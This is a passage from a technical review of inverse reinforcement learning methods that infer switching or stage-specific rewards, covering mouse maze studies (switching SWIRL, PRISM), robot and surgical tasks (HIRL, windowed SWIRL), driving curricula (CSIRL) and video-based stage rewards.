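A different labyrinth has become the standard test for these methods. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, ten thirsty mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching maze with 127 nodes. A port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just drunk therefore has a good reason to leave the port, even though it most wanted to be there a moment earlier.

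Earlier applications of inverse reinforcement learning to this experiment used selected trajectories that resembled one another and lasted about 20 steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the whole record into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. Its method, switching SWIRL, is unrelated to the windowed SWIRL for robots. The probability of switching, $p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t)$, depends on the mouse's position $s_t$, so a mouse can be more likely to switch goals at the water port than elsewhere. The rewards can also depend on the last $L$ positions rather than only the current one.

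Including or omitting each of these two features gives four versions of the method. The version with neither corresponds to hierarchical inverse Q-learning, and the one with only state-dependent switching corresponds to the model of Nguyen and colleagues. Ke and colleagues first compared the versions on a simulated grid where the expert alternated between home and water and received water only once per visit. Only the version with both features recovered the rewards accurately. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated expert was designed to have both kinds of dependence.

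On the mouse data, both features improved the prediction of held-out trajectories. With $K=3$ and $L=2$, the three rewards could naturally be interpreted as water, home and exploration. Segments with the water intention consistently ended near a visit to the port, although the method was not given the port's location. In the exploration mode, the reward for leaving the port was 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for arriving from elsewhere.

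The rewards probably depend on a history of more than two positions. Versions with $L=3$ and $L=4$ predicted the mice's behavior even better, though they produced similar segments. Longer histories take more computation because the number of possible histories grows as $127^L$, which is already 16,129 for $L=2$. A run with $L=2$ took 15 to 30 minutes, while one with $L=4$ took two to three hours on a different processor.

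### PRISM: a recurrent network as the switching rule

Instead of listing histories, one can train a network to summarise them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM. At each step $t$, a small recurrent network receives an observation $\varphi_t$, updates its internal memory and outputs a weight $f_k(t)$ for each intention. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The posterior probability of intention $k$ is then

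$$w_{t,k}=\frac{f_k(t)\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_j(t)\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

In the corridor example, if the network gives water a weight of 0.7, the step left from Middle again lowers the probability of water to 0.23. But the expert's next action no longer changes that figure. To see why, consider the probability of all the actions and intentions together, given the observations:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}f_{z_t}(t)\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

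Each factor contains at most one intention. The network's memory carries information from one step to the next, but it is computed from the observations, not the hidden intentions. The intentions at different steps are therefore independent given the observations, so no backward pass is necessary. But a later action can correct the posterior for an earlier step only indirectly, by changing what the network learns in training.

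The maximisation step also separates. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and weighting it by the posteriors gives

$$\sum_{t,k}w_{t,k}\log f_k(t)+\sum_{t,k}w_{t,k}\log\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum involves only the network, which is trained to reproduce the posteriors. The second splits into one problem per reward, and the method of Kalweit and colleagues solves each in closed form. This separation is exact, but in the labyrinth test Sheng and colleagues added two penalties on rapid changes in the network's output, so the training there is not pure expectation-maximisation.

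The computation in the expectation step falls from the order of $HK^2$ to $HK$. This makes little difference with three intentions. Computing the posteriors took 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds per round on the labyrinth data. The practical advantage over switching SWIRL is that the method doesn't require choosing a history length or building a table of all possible histories.

#### Three tests

In the first test, switching depends on accumulated experience. A simulated expert on a 25-cell grid heads for a goal, and its frustration count $c$ rises by one each time it meets a barrier. It changes its aim with probability $0.15c$, up to 0.9, and each change resets the count. With 1,024 trajectories, PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, but hierarchical inverse Q-learning came close even though it doesn't track this count.

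Sheng and colleagues also compared the values of the learned policies with those of the true ones. For the intention to abandon the goal, PRISM's average error was 5.60, against 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning and 6.74 for a single reward fitted in closed form. For the intention to reach the goal, the errors were 2.40, 2.51 and 2.06 respectively. The single reward therefore had the lowest error for reaching the goal, although Sheng and colleagues state that PRISM had the lowest for both intentions. That result would make sense if most of the data came from an expert still heading for the goal.

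The second test uses the 238 mouse trajectories. With three intentions, PRISM again identifies water, home and exploration. Its held-out log-likelihood is −0.65 per step, against −0.73 for switching SWIRL with $L=2$. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for the action the mouse took. The comparison leaves out the SWIRL versions with $L=3$ and $L=4$, which had outperformed $L=2$ in Ke and colleagues' tests.

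The third test applies PRISM to BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control. PRISM needs a finite list of states and actions, so Sheng and colleagues passed each camera image through a pretrained vision network and grouped the results into 2,048 states. They grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions. With $K=4$, the inferred intentions correspond to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments while otherwise idle. The boundaries between intentions look consistent across objects and settings, but the researchers chose the names themselves and did not compare the segments with independent labels. They also did not compare PRISM with another method that infers several intentions.

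#### An action that helps to predict itself

PRISM's likelihood scores have a problem. In the tests on grids and mice, the observation $\varphi_t$ consists of the current state and action, so the network's weights at step $t$ can depend on the action whose probability the model has to predict.

Suppose that one policy turns left with probability 0.9, the other turns right with probability 0.9, and the mouse chooses between them by a coin toss. The best prediction made before seeing the action gives each turn a probability of 0.5. But a network that has already received the action can put all its weight on the policy that favours it, so the model assigns 0.9 to whichever turn the mouse takes. The values for left and right add up to 1.8, so they are not probabilities of the mouse's next action.

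Ke and colleagues compute switching SWIRL's score from the forward pass, where the weights at each step depend only on what came before. If PRISM's score uses the network's output directly, −0.65 and −0.73 measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that PRISM predicts mouse behavior better. The leak may not explain the whole gap, though, because in preliminary experiments Sheng and colleagues report a comparable likelihood for a switching rule based on the previous intention and observation. A clean test would leave the current action out of $\varphi_t$ and repeat the comparison.

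### Choosing the number of rewards

The same leak makes PRISM's likelihood a poor guide to the number of intentions. The labyrinth has four actions, so with $K=4$ the model could devote one policy to each action and use the network to select the policy that matches the action it had just received. It would then score almost perfectly even on a mouse that moved at random. The penalties on rapid change discourage this in the labyrinth, but the BridgeData test had no such penalties. The table shows the held-out log-likelihoods.

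| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice partly because they see the score plateau from $K=4$ onwards. The gains shrink, but the score is still rising at $K=6$. For the robot, they chose four intentions because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

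Methods without this leak face a similar choice. Switching SWIRL predicted the mice's behavior better with four intentions than with three, but the fourth mainly split exploration into two similar rewards, so Ke and colleagues presented the result with three. Nguyen and colleagues dropped a third taxi reward because it resembled one of the others. Both groups used their own judgment about which rewards were worth distinguishing. Zhu and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that a scientist should choose the level of detail that suits the question.

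When $K$ is left open, researchers must still choose a constant such as $\alpha$, which controls how readily the model adds subgoals. Zhu and colleagues also note that such models often create redundant intentions and switch rapidly among them. The finding that a mouse has three intentions is therefore best read as a description at a chosen level of detail.

### Local optima and unknown dynamics

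Expectation-maximisation can also stop at a poor answer for any given $K$. In the simplest case, every intention starts with the same reward and the same switching probabilities. All the posteriors are then equal, every reward receives the same update, and the intentions never separate. Random starting points prevent this problem but not other poor answers, so Nguyen and colleagues ran the algorithm 20 times. PRISM's results probably contain an example. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer, their results table shows that three intentions scored −0.871 on the labyrinth, the same as a single intention.

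Most of these methods also need the transition distribution. It is obvious in a maze, and elsewhere one can estimate it by counting what follows each state and action. Estimating it is harder for the robot, because about a quarter of the states in a typical BridgeData trajectory occur only once in that trajectory. Ke and colleagues tried a version of switching SWIRL that doesn't need the transition distribution. On their simulated grid, its rewards had a correlation of 0.74 with the true rewards, and its reward maps were noisier than the standard version's.

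Prediction scores may not reveal an error in the assumed transition dynamics. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and PRISM give every state and action its own reward, and such a reward can reproduce any table of action probabilities. If the assumed dynamics are wrong, the closed-form solution compensates by changing the inferred rewards, so the predicted actions and the likelihood stay the same.

### Does better prediction show that the intentions are real?

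The same reasoning limits what we can learn about the rewards from prediction, even when the dynamics are right. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, fitting $K$ rewards is equivalent to fitting $K$ policies by behavioural cloning. A good predictive score then supports the division into policies but is not evidence for the rewards behind them. In the labyrinth, the rewards in switching SWIRL depend only on position, which restricts the policies, so its predictions there are a somewhat better test of the rewards.

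In a second experiment, Ke and colleagues analysed mice wandering in an empty arena as sequences of nine behaviours, such as sniffing, grooming and pausing. The state was the current behaviour and the action was the next one. Switching SWIRL predicted held-out sequences better than a standard hidden Markov model without rewards, which they take as evidence that learning rewards helps. But when the reward depends on just the current behaviour and the next, the two models can express the same tables of probabilities, so the advantage must come from how the fitting works, for example from better starting points or less overfitting.

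Even if the expert does switch between policies, its reward may not have changed. As in the corridor, the recorded state may omit something that affects the expert's decisions, such as the time since a mouse at the water port last drank. One fixed reward that depends on position and thirst might explain behavior that seems to come from two intentions.

The labyrinth studies do not rule this out. In the comparison by Ke and colleagues, the single-reward method used only the current position, while the best versions with three rewards also used earlier positions. A single-reward method with the same history would have been a more informative baseline, especially since longer histories kept improving the predictions.

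Evidence from outside the fitted actions is more persuasive. The water segments end at the port, even though the method was not given its location. In the empty arena, Ke and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. The correlations for the five intentions were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27, so two of the rewards correlate moderately with a signal that the method never used, and one has almost no correlation with it. Jha and colleagues used their fitted models to generate long stretches of new behaviour, which reproduced key features of how the real mice performed. This is harder than predicting the next action, because the model's mistakes accumulate.

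Behaviour may also have no sharp segments. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* that animals often combine several tendencies at once. A mouse grooming its side, for example, may be using one pattern to groom and another to turn. Their model gives each pattern a weight that can vary smoothly, so no step has to belong to just one pattern. A model with $K$ exclusive intentions would have to assign each such step to either grooming or turning, or add an intention for the combination.

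## How can a task be cut into stages before or during training?

Methods that infer hidden switches estimate the segments and the rewards together, so a mistake in one can distort the other. Robotics researchers often identify the stages separately. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a human expert supplies the subgoals while the robot learns. An automatic method can instead end a stage where the expert's way of moving changes, which it can detect before training starts. It can also end a stage at the point in a demonstration beyond which the learner has not yet learned what to do, and this point moves as training goes on.

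### Finding changes in the expert's motion

Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning looks for changes in the expert's motion. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, treat a task as an unknown list of subgoals, and a robot succeeds only if it reaches all of them in order. They assume that the motion changes character at each subgoal and does so in every demonstration. A hand reaching for a cup, for instance, slows down, closes, and then moves off in a new direction. The method finds these places as follows:

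1. Slide a short window along each demonstration and treat the states inside it as one data point.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the windows from all the demonstrations. The algorithm chooses the number of Gaussians itself.
3. Assign each window to its most likely Gaussian, and mark a transition wherever two successive windows belong to different ones.
4. Fit a second mixture to the states and times at which the transitions occurred. Each of its Gaussians defines an ellipsoidal region. These regions, ordered by time, are the subgoals.

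The method uses Gaussians because, if the present state is Gaussian and the next state is a linear function of it plus Gaussian noise, the two states together have a Gaussian distribution. Each Gaussian in a mixture can therefore represent one linear rule of motion, and a transition is a switch from one Gaussian to another. The method only has to detect that the rule has changed, which takes much less data than estimating the rules accurately, and Krishnan's group typically had five demonstrations.

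The last step filters out accidents. If one demonstrator hesitates halfway to the shelf, the third step may mark a transition there, but no other demonstration will have one nearby. Windowed SWIRL, a later method from the same group, keeps only clusters that contain a transition from every demonstration. This is strict, because a real stage disappears if the detector misses its end in a single demonstration. Windowed SWIRL also subtracts the first state in each window from the others, so that it groups windows by movement instead of by place.

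### From segments to rewards

If reaching the second subgoal counts only after the first, the robot must remember which subgoals it has reached. Krishnan and colleagues add a list $v$ of $k$ zeros to the state, one for each subgoal. Entry $i$ becomes 1 when the robot reaches region $i$, if it has already reached region $i-1$. Four subgoals give 16 possible lists, but only five can occur because the entries change to 1 in order. The list therefore multiplies the number of states by only $k+1$, whereas recording the whole history would make that number grow exponentially with the horizon.

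The method then applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to the augmented state, with the reward

$$r\big((s,v),a\big)=\theta_f^{\top}\phi(s,a)+\theta_v^{\top}v.$$

This reward is only partly local, because the feature weights $\theta_f$ are the same in every stage. For each completed stage, $\theta_v$ only adds a constant to the reward at every step from then on. These constants encourage the robot to finish stages, but they cannot reward a closed gripper while it carries the cup and penalize it once the cup is on the shelf, so the interference between carrying and releasing would remain. Removing it would require features that multiply $\phi$ by the entries of $v$.

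Windowed SWIRL does give each segment a reward of its own:

$$r_i(s)=-(s-\mu_i)^{\top}C_i\,(s-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of the next subgoal region. In the simplest version, $C_i$ is the inverse of the covariance of the states in the segment, so a deviation costs more in a direction in which the expert hardly varied. Suppose that while the expert carries the cup, its height has a standard deviation of 1 cm and its horizontal position one of 20 cm, and that the two are uncorrelated. Being 1 cm too high then costs as much as being 20 cm short of the shelf. (The printed formula inverts the sum of $ss^{\top}$, which is proportional to the covariance only if one first subtracts the mean from the states. Without that step, a height that stayed at exactly 30 cm could get a small weight instead of a large one.)

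This version does not need the expert's actions, so a recording of a person's movements could be enough. The group concedes that it is not truly inverse reinforcement learning, because it does not look for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour a good plan. When the actions are available, windowed SWIRL can instead fit $C_i$ by the maximum-entropy method, using a separate model of the dynamics for each segment.

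The robot then learns one policy for the whole task by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of every action in every augmented state. The value of an action in the grasping stage includes the reward the robot can expect in the placing stage, so it can learn a grip that makes placing easier. Training each stage separately would lose this connection, and the robot would have to relearn facts common to all stages, such as that collisions are bad, in each one.

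### Parking with and without a record of speed

In the main simulated test, a car with noisy steering has 200 steps to stop between two obstacles, and it receives a reward of 1 only if it parks. From five demonstrations, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it to the right angle before reversing. After 1,250 training episodes with the resulting reward, the car parked 93% of the time. It parked 60% of the time with a single maximum-entropy reward from the same demonstrations, and 17% of the time with a policy that copied the demonstrations directly.

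Krishnan and colleagues then hid the car's velocity, so the policy received only position and angle. The car passes through similar positions while pulling forward and reversing, so these inputs don't determine which it should do. The expert's choice at Middle similarly depends on whether it has been to Water. After 2,000 episodes, the method with subgoals parked successfully 86% of the time, while the single reward and the copied policy each stayed below 10%. In a later version of this test, windowed SWIRL scored 95% and a single maximum-entropy reward scored 0%.

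The single-reward method had no memory, so these tests compare a global reward without memory against a reward that has one. A third variant helps separate the effect of memory from that of inferring rewards. It keeps the same subgoals and tracks progress through them, but infers no reward from the demonstrations. Its reward is minus the squared distance to the next subgoal. Each method's highest average reward during training was as follows.

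| Reward | Velocity visible | Velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| One maximum-entropy reward | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Distance to the next subgoal | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The table repeats some of its figures for learning speed in two columns, so small differences in learning speed deserve little weight. But when the velocity is hidden, finding the subgoals and tracking progress clearly provide nearly all of the improvement. Inferring a reward adds little to the best result, though it may still speed up learning.

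Other kinds of memory can also work. In a grid world with two rooms, the agent has to collect a reward in the far room and return to its starting point. Adding the last few positions to the state was enough to solve this task because the rooms are close together. Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning came within 7% of that method's learning speed. The explicit progress list would have an advantage if the first subgoal were further back in time than the record of positions reaches.

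The researchers also tested whether windowed SWIRL still works when the environment changes. They gave it 100 demonstrations of parking, then altered the car so that turning right also made it accelerate. The success rate of the policy that copied the demonstrated actions fell from 95% to zero because it drove into an obstacle. Windowed SWIRL did much better, although the success rate of the version that ignores actions still fell by 16%. A single maximum-entropy reward also did well, so the test supports learning a reward instead of copying actions, but it doesn't show that several rewards work better than one.

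### Gauze and a surgical robot

The physical tests used a da Vinci, a surgical robot that surgeons normally operate by remote control. In one task, the robot had to grasp the loose end of a sheet of gauze, lift it, and pull it flat. The researchers provided 15 demonstrations, averaging about 48 actions each. Windowed SWIRL divided them into four segments, corresponding to reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning. No single measurement was enough to find all four, because the load on the wrist, the height of the tool and the flatness of the gauze changed at different points.

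The score in the table is minus the unevenness of the gauze, added up over the task, so values nearer zero are better.

| Method | Practice runs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 100 | −8,210 | Never grasped the gauze |
| One cloned policy | 0 | −7,591 | Reached the gauze but did not grasp it |
| A cloned policy for each segment | 0 | −3,516 | Completed the task |
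| Windowed SWIRL, starting from those policies | 100 | −3,110 | Completed the task |

About 91% of windowed SWIRL's improvement over a single cloned policy came from cloning each segment separately, which involves no reward. Local rewards and practice together accounted for the rest. Without the cloned policies as a starting point, windowed SWIRL completed only the first two of the four stages. Dividing the task into stages therefore helped this robot a great deal, mainly by giving it a simple policy for each stage.

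In the other task, the robot had to move to the start of a line drawn on gauze and then cut along it. The five demonstrations traced straight lines without cutting. Windowed SWIRL found two segments. Its reward for moving into position depended on the distance to the starting point, and its reward for cutting depended mostly on the distance from the line. Neither ordinary Q-learning nor a single cloned policy could do the combined task. Windowed SWIRL succeeded in 11 of 15 trials on various sequences of curves and straight lines. Two failures came from imprecise movement and two from the gauze deforming under the blade.

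The local reward for cutting also generalised to shapes that the demonstrations did not include. On straight lines, windowed SWIRL missed the line by 0.21 cm, and a policy cloned from the cutting segment alone missed it by 0.23 cm. On a curve with a radius of 3 cm, the errors were 0.57 cm and 3.03 cm. A reward should ideally transfer like this, since staying close to the line is the right aim whatever its shape. However, windowed SWIRL had also practised for 25 episodes, while the cloned policy had no practice. Windowed SWIRL's error rose above the permitted 1 cm when the radius was 2 cm or less.

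Neither robot task included a method that infers a single reward from the demonstrations, so the results do not directly compare local and global rewards. They do show that windowed SWIRL can work on a real robot with few demonstrations.

### When a change in motion is not a change of aim

Cutting a task by its dynamics works only if the dynamics change where the stages do. Krishnan and colleagues built two environments in which this assumption causes problems. One is a maze with a single path to the exit. The method finds segments because the path has corners, but an ordinary inferred reward already reveals the whole path, so the extra states bring no benefit and slow learning by 60%. The other is a pinball table that the agent tilts to move a ball. The ball changes direction whenever it hits an obstacle, and the method tends to treat each collision as the end of a stage, although the goal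 stays the same.

The method can also make the opposite mistake. If an expert carries a cup steadily past a checkpoint on the way to the shelf, the motion may not change there, so the method would miss the checkpoint even if stopping there had been part of the task.

Fixing the stages in advance also risks failure when the robot's situation differs from the demonstrations. Windowed SWIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds and passes through the same regions in the same order. If an obstacle later blocks one of these regions, the robot cannot complete the sequence, even if there is another way to finish the task. The group points out that the robot can at least detect the problem, since it can record which regions it can reach. In hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, each region also applies only during a certain interval of time, so a robot that moves more slowly than the demonstrators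 may arrive too late for the visit to count.

### Cutting where the learner is uncertain

The curricular subgoal algorithm, CSIRL, takes the next subgoal from the part of a demonstration where the learner no longer knows what to do, rather than looking for stages in the expert's motion. Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to remedy the noise and error propagation that they attribute to global rewards. A journal version appeared in 2025 in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*.

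CSIRL builds on soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which an actor network chooses actions and critic networks estimate the long-run value of those actions. CSIRL uses five critics, which start from different random weights. With training, their estimates become similar in familiar situations but usually still differ in unfamiliar ones. CSIRL defines the learner's uncertainty $U(s_p^e)$ at a demonstration state $s_p^e$ as the variance of these estimates.

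The algorithm goes through a demonstration from the beginning and keeps a running average of the uncertainty, in which each new value counts for a fifth. It selects the first state whose uncertainty is more than five times the average up to that point:

$$g=s_p^e\quad\text{for the smallest } p \text{ such that}\quad \frac{U(s_p^e)}{U_{p-1}^{\text{avg}}}>5.$$

The table applies this rule to made-up uncertainties for a seven-state demonstration, once early in training and once later. The running average starts at the first value.

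| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, early | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Ratio to average | – | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.09 | **5.83** | | |
| Uncertainty, later | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Ratio to average | – | 1.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.13 | **6.91** |

Early on, state 4 becomes the subgoal. As the learner practises reaching it, the critics are trained on more of the states around it, and their estimates for those states begin to converge. The subgoal then moves to state 6. If no state exceeds the threshold, the natural subgoal is the end of the demonstration.

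The rule responds to sudden jumps in uncertainty rather than to high uncertainty. If the uncertainty rises by 50% at every step, it is 58 times higher after ten steps, but the average rises too, so the ratio never reaches five. A tiny disagreement between the critics can trigger the rule if they agreed almost perfectly a few steps earlier, at the start. Completely untrained critics might disagree about equally everywhere, leaving no jump to find. CSIRL reduces this problem by first taking 1,280 random actions and storing the results, which gives the critics some experience close to the start.

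In examples from a simulated roundabout, the subgoal moved from the entrance to the first exit, which the car has to pass, and then to the second exit, where it has to leave. At an intersection, it moved from the start of the turn to the middle and then to the exit lane. These are sensible places to divide the tasks, but the subgoals depend on the learner as well as the expert, and another learner could produce different stages from the same demonstration. So the subgoals are weak evidence of how the expert divided the task, if the expert divided it at all.

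### Two rewards for each subgoal

CSIRL adds up two rewards. The matching reward, which should draw the learner towards the subgoal, appears in print as

$$r_m=\psi(s',g)-\gamma\,\psi(s,g),$$

where $\psi$ is a squared distance. This has the wrong sign. With $\gamma=0.99$, a car that moves from a distance of 10 to a distance of 9 receives $81-99=-18$, while a car that moves away to a distance of 11 receives $121-99=22$.

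The definition of $\psi$ is probably missing a minus sign. With the sign corrected, the reward is 18 for approaching, −22 for moving away, and −1 for standing still. Even the corrected reward is not exactly potential-based shaping, because the discount factor multiplies the old distance instead of the new one. The experiments support the missing-sign explanation, because a variant of CSIRL that uses only the matching reward does well on several driving tasks, which would be unlikely if the reward drove cars away from their subgoals.

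The other part is the intrinsic reward, $r_\omega(s,a,g)$, a neural network with parameters $\omega$. Its purpose is to supply what distance leaves out, such as the need to slow down before a bend. Liu and colleagues train it by working out how a change in the reward would change the policy. The critic's parameters $\phi$ and the actor's parameters $\theta$ each take one step of gradient descent:

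$$\phi'=\phi-\alpha_1\nabla_\phi L_Q(\phi,\omega),\qquad \theta'=\theta-\alpha_2\nabla_\theta L_\pi(\theta,\phi').$$

The critic's loss $L_Q$ contains the reward, so $\phi'$ depends on $\omega$, and $\theta'$ depends on $\omega$ through $\phi'$. The algorithm then measures how well the updated policy predicts the expert's actions, using a behaviour-cloning loss $L_{\text{meta}}$, and passes the gradient back through both updates by the chain rule:

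$$\nabla_\omega L_{\text{meta}}=\nabla_{\theta'}L_{\text{meta}}\;\nabla_{\phi'}\theta'\;\nabla_\omega\phi'.$$

Suppose the expert brakes before a bend and the current policy does not. A slightly higher reward for braking there would raise the critic's value for braking, and the actor would then brake more often. That would bring the policy closer to the expert, so the gradient raises the reward for braking.

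The intrinsic reward is a training signal and is weak evidence of what the expert wanted. It only has to bring the policy closer to the expert's behavior at the next update, so it depends on the current policy. A different learner might need a different reward, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether theirs could train a new learner.

### What is local about the reward

CSIRL learns a single reward function for all stages. Its network takes the state, the action and the current subgoal as inputs, and gives different rewards for different subgoals. The subgoal is therefore part of the augmented state. Because the stages share a network, preferences common to all of them can carry over, but data on one stage can also influence the reward for another.

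In windowed SWIRL, the reward changes in every episode when the robot reaches a region. CSIRL instead moves the subgoal when the critics' uncertainty changes, so the reward is local to a phase of training. The actor does not receive the subgoal and has to learn a single policy from the state alone, so CSIRL does not help when the expert acts differently in the same state before and after some event.

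Training can also keep using rewards from earlier subgoals. The printed algorithm stores each experience with the reward for the subgoal at that time, in a memory that holds up to a million experiences. A car learning to leave the roundabout may therefore still train on rewards for staying near the entrance. These older rewards become less common in the memory as new experience accumulates, but the printed algorithm does not remove them when the subgoal moves.

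Training can also become unstable when one policy sets subgoals and another carries them out, because the subgoals that the upper policy learned to set become obsolete as the lower policy improves. Singh and Namboodiri's method, CRISP, repeatedly relabels a handful of demonstrations to keep the subgoals within reach of the current lower policy. It also uses inverse reinforcement learning to regularise training. Like CSIRL, it adapts the stages to the learner's present ability.

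### How well the curriculum works

The main test of CSIRL uses four simulated driving tasks, in which a car has to drive fast on a highway, pass a junction where other traffic merges, turn at an intersection, or take the second exit from a roundabout. The car observes only itself and the five nearest vehicles. Liu and colleagues added lanes to the intersection and the roundabout and more traffic to the roundabout, so their scores on these two tasks are not comparable with results on the original versions. A planning algorithm supplied 25 demonstrations for each task. The table shows the share of the route that the car completed, averaged over five training runs.

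| Method | Highway | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRL | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Best other imitation method | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Soft actor-critic, distance reward | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random actions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

IQ-Learn, the strongest competitor overall, learns long-run values directly from demonstrations. On the highway and merging tasks, it improved quickly at first but then stopped improving, which is consistent with the later parts of the route being the problem. CSIRL's lead is far larger than the variation between training runs. On the tasks where the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, CSIRL was still ahead with only one.

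These scores measure progress along the route, not the proportion of successful drives. A score of 0.74 could mean that about three quarters of the cars arrived or that every car stopped three quarters of the way round. The other methods also scored very low. Behaviour cloning with 25 expert demonstrations completed only 10% of the highway route, and at the intersection it did slightly worse than random actions. Three of the other methods all averaged exactly 0.32 at the intersection, so they may have failed at the same place, perhaps where the turn begins. CSIRL clearly solved a problem that the other methods did not, but comparing it with methods that hardly work is a poor way to measure how much the subgoals contribute.

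Ordinary soft actor-critic failed with a reward that depended on distance. CSIRL's matching reward also depends on distance, but its target is an intermediate state that an expert visited. Part of CSIRL's advantage may come from these closer targets, although it also had demonstrations and an additional learned reward.

The researchers removed the learned intrinsic reward to measure its contribution. The variant that kept the moving subgoals and the matching reward did almost as well as the full method on the merging task. On the intersection and the roundabout, its average performance was competitive, but its results varied much more between runs. The full method was far better only on the highway. The intrinsic reward therefore seems to make training more reliable and to be essential on the highway, but a reward based on distance to subgoals, with no inferred preferences, provides much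 of the performance. Hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern in the parking test.

Outside driving, the results are mixed. In AntUMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a U-shaped maze, CSIRL and IQ-Learn performed about equally well, and both outperformed the other methods by a factor of about ten on average. Subgoals were therefore not required in this maze, even though it has an obvious sequence of places to reach. In Relocate, which is much closer to the cup example, a simulated hand has to reach a ball, grasp it and move it to a target. CSIRL was the only method with a positive total reward. This is encouraging for tasks in which one stage depends on another, but a positive total doesn't show how often the ball reached the target.

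Liu and colleagues note that the method assumes an optimal expert, because states from a poor demonstration can produce unstable, conflicting subgoals. They also note that it is unsuitable for tasks that repeat a short skill, such as wiping a table back and forth. A learner that has mastered one stroke will already be familiar with the next, so its uncertainty may not jump when a new stage begins. Clustering changes of motion by time as well as place could separate the strokes, but only if all the demonstrators wipe at about the same pace.

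## How are stage rewards learned from robot demonstrations on video?

Windowed SWIRL and CSIRL divide a task using measurements such as the position of a gripper or the speed of a car. A camera supplies only images, and many video demonstrations do not include the expert's actions. For such recordings, several robotics groups train a network to estimate from recent images which stage the task has reached and how much of that stage is complete. They use this estimate as the reward instead of trying to recover the reward that the expert was maximising.

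Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, give two reasons for moving away from inverse reinforcement learning: many rewards explain the same behaviour, and the inferred reward is sensitive to relevant information missing from the observations. Both problems make the approach hard to scale to long tasks with large inputs such as images.

A simpler alternative rewards a robot for making the camera image resemble a picture of the finished task, but this works poorly when the task has stages. For example, to put a cup away in a drawer, a robot must first open the drawer, which makes the scene look less like the final picture, in which the drawer is closed.

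### How far this is still inverse reinforcement learning

These methods are inverse reinforcement learning only in the broad sense that they turn demonstrations into a reward. They don't search for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal or soft-optimal. The designer decides in advance that later stages get a higher reward and, usually, that progress within a stage rises steadily with time. The demonstrations only show what each degree of progress looks like. If an expert wanders for ten seconds before grasping a cup, a maximum-entropy method uses the wandering as evidence about the reward, while a progress method labels it as ten seconds of progress.

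The resulting score is closer to a long-run value than to a reward. If the expert receives the same negative reward at every step and there is no discounting, the expert's long-run value is proportional to minus the number of steps remaining. A score that rises evenly from 0 at the start of a demonstration to 1 at the end is this value, shifted and rescaled. A robot may learn well from such a score, but the score is not evidence of what the expert wanted at each stage.

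The common design has four parts:

1. Divide each demonstration into stages, so that every frame has a stage label.
2. Train a classifier to predict the stage from recent images.
3. Train a second network to predict how much of the stage is complete, usually with elapsed time as the target.
4. Combine the two predictions into one score that rises through the whole task.

### Two forerunners, DrS and REDS

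*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) already adds a learned score to a stage number, but it gets the stage from the simulator. The reward for reaching state $s'$ in stage $k$ is $k+\tfrac13\tanh(D_k(s'))$, where $D_k$ is a separate classifier for each stage. Each classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got beyond its stage from attempts that did not, so it needs failures as well as successes but no expert demonstrations. The learned term stays between −1/3 and 1/3, so every state in a later stage earns more than any state in an earlier one. The classifiers can still tell successes from failures after the policy has learned the task, so the reward does not go flat the way GAIL's does. *DrS* learned a pick-and-place reward on 74 objects, and new policies trained with it on 1,600 other objects did about as well as policies trained with a hand-written reward. With only one stage, the method did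 about as well on the original objects, but its reward failed to train policies for the new ones. Most of the experiments used the simulator's state instead of images.

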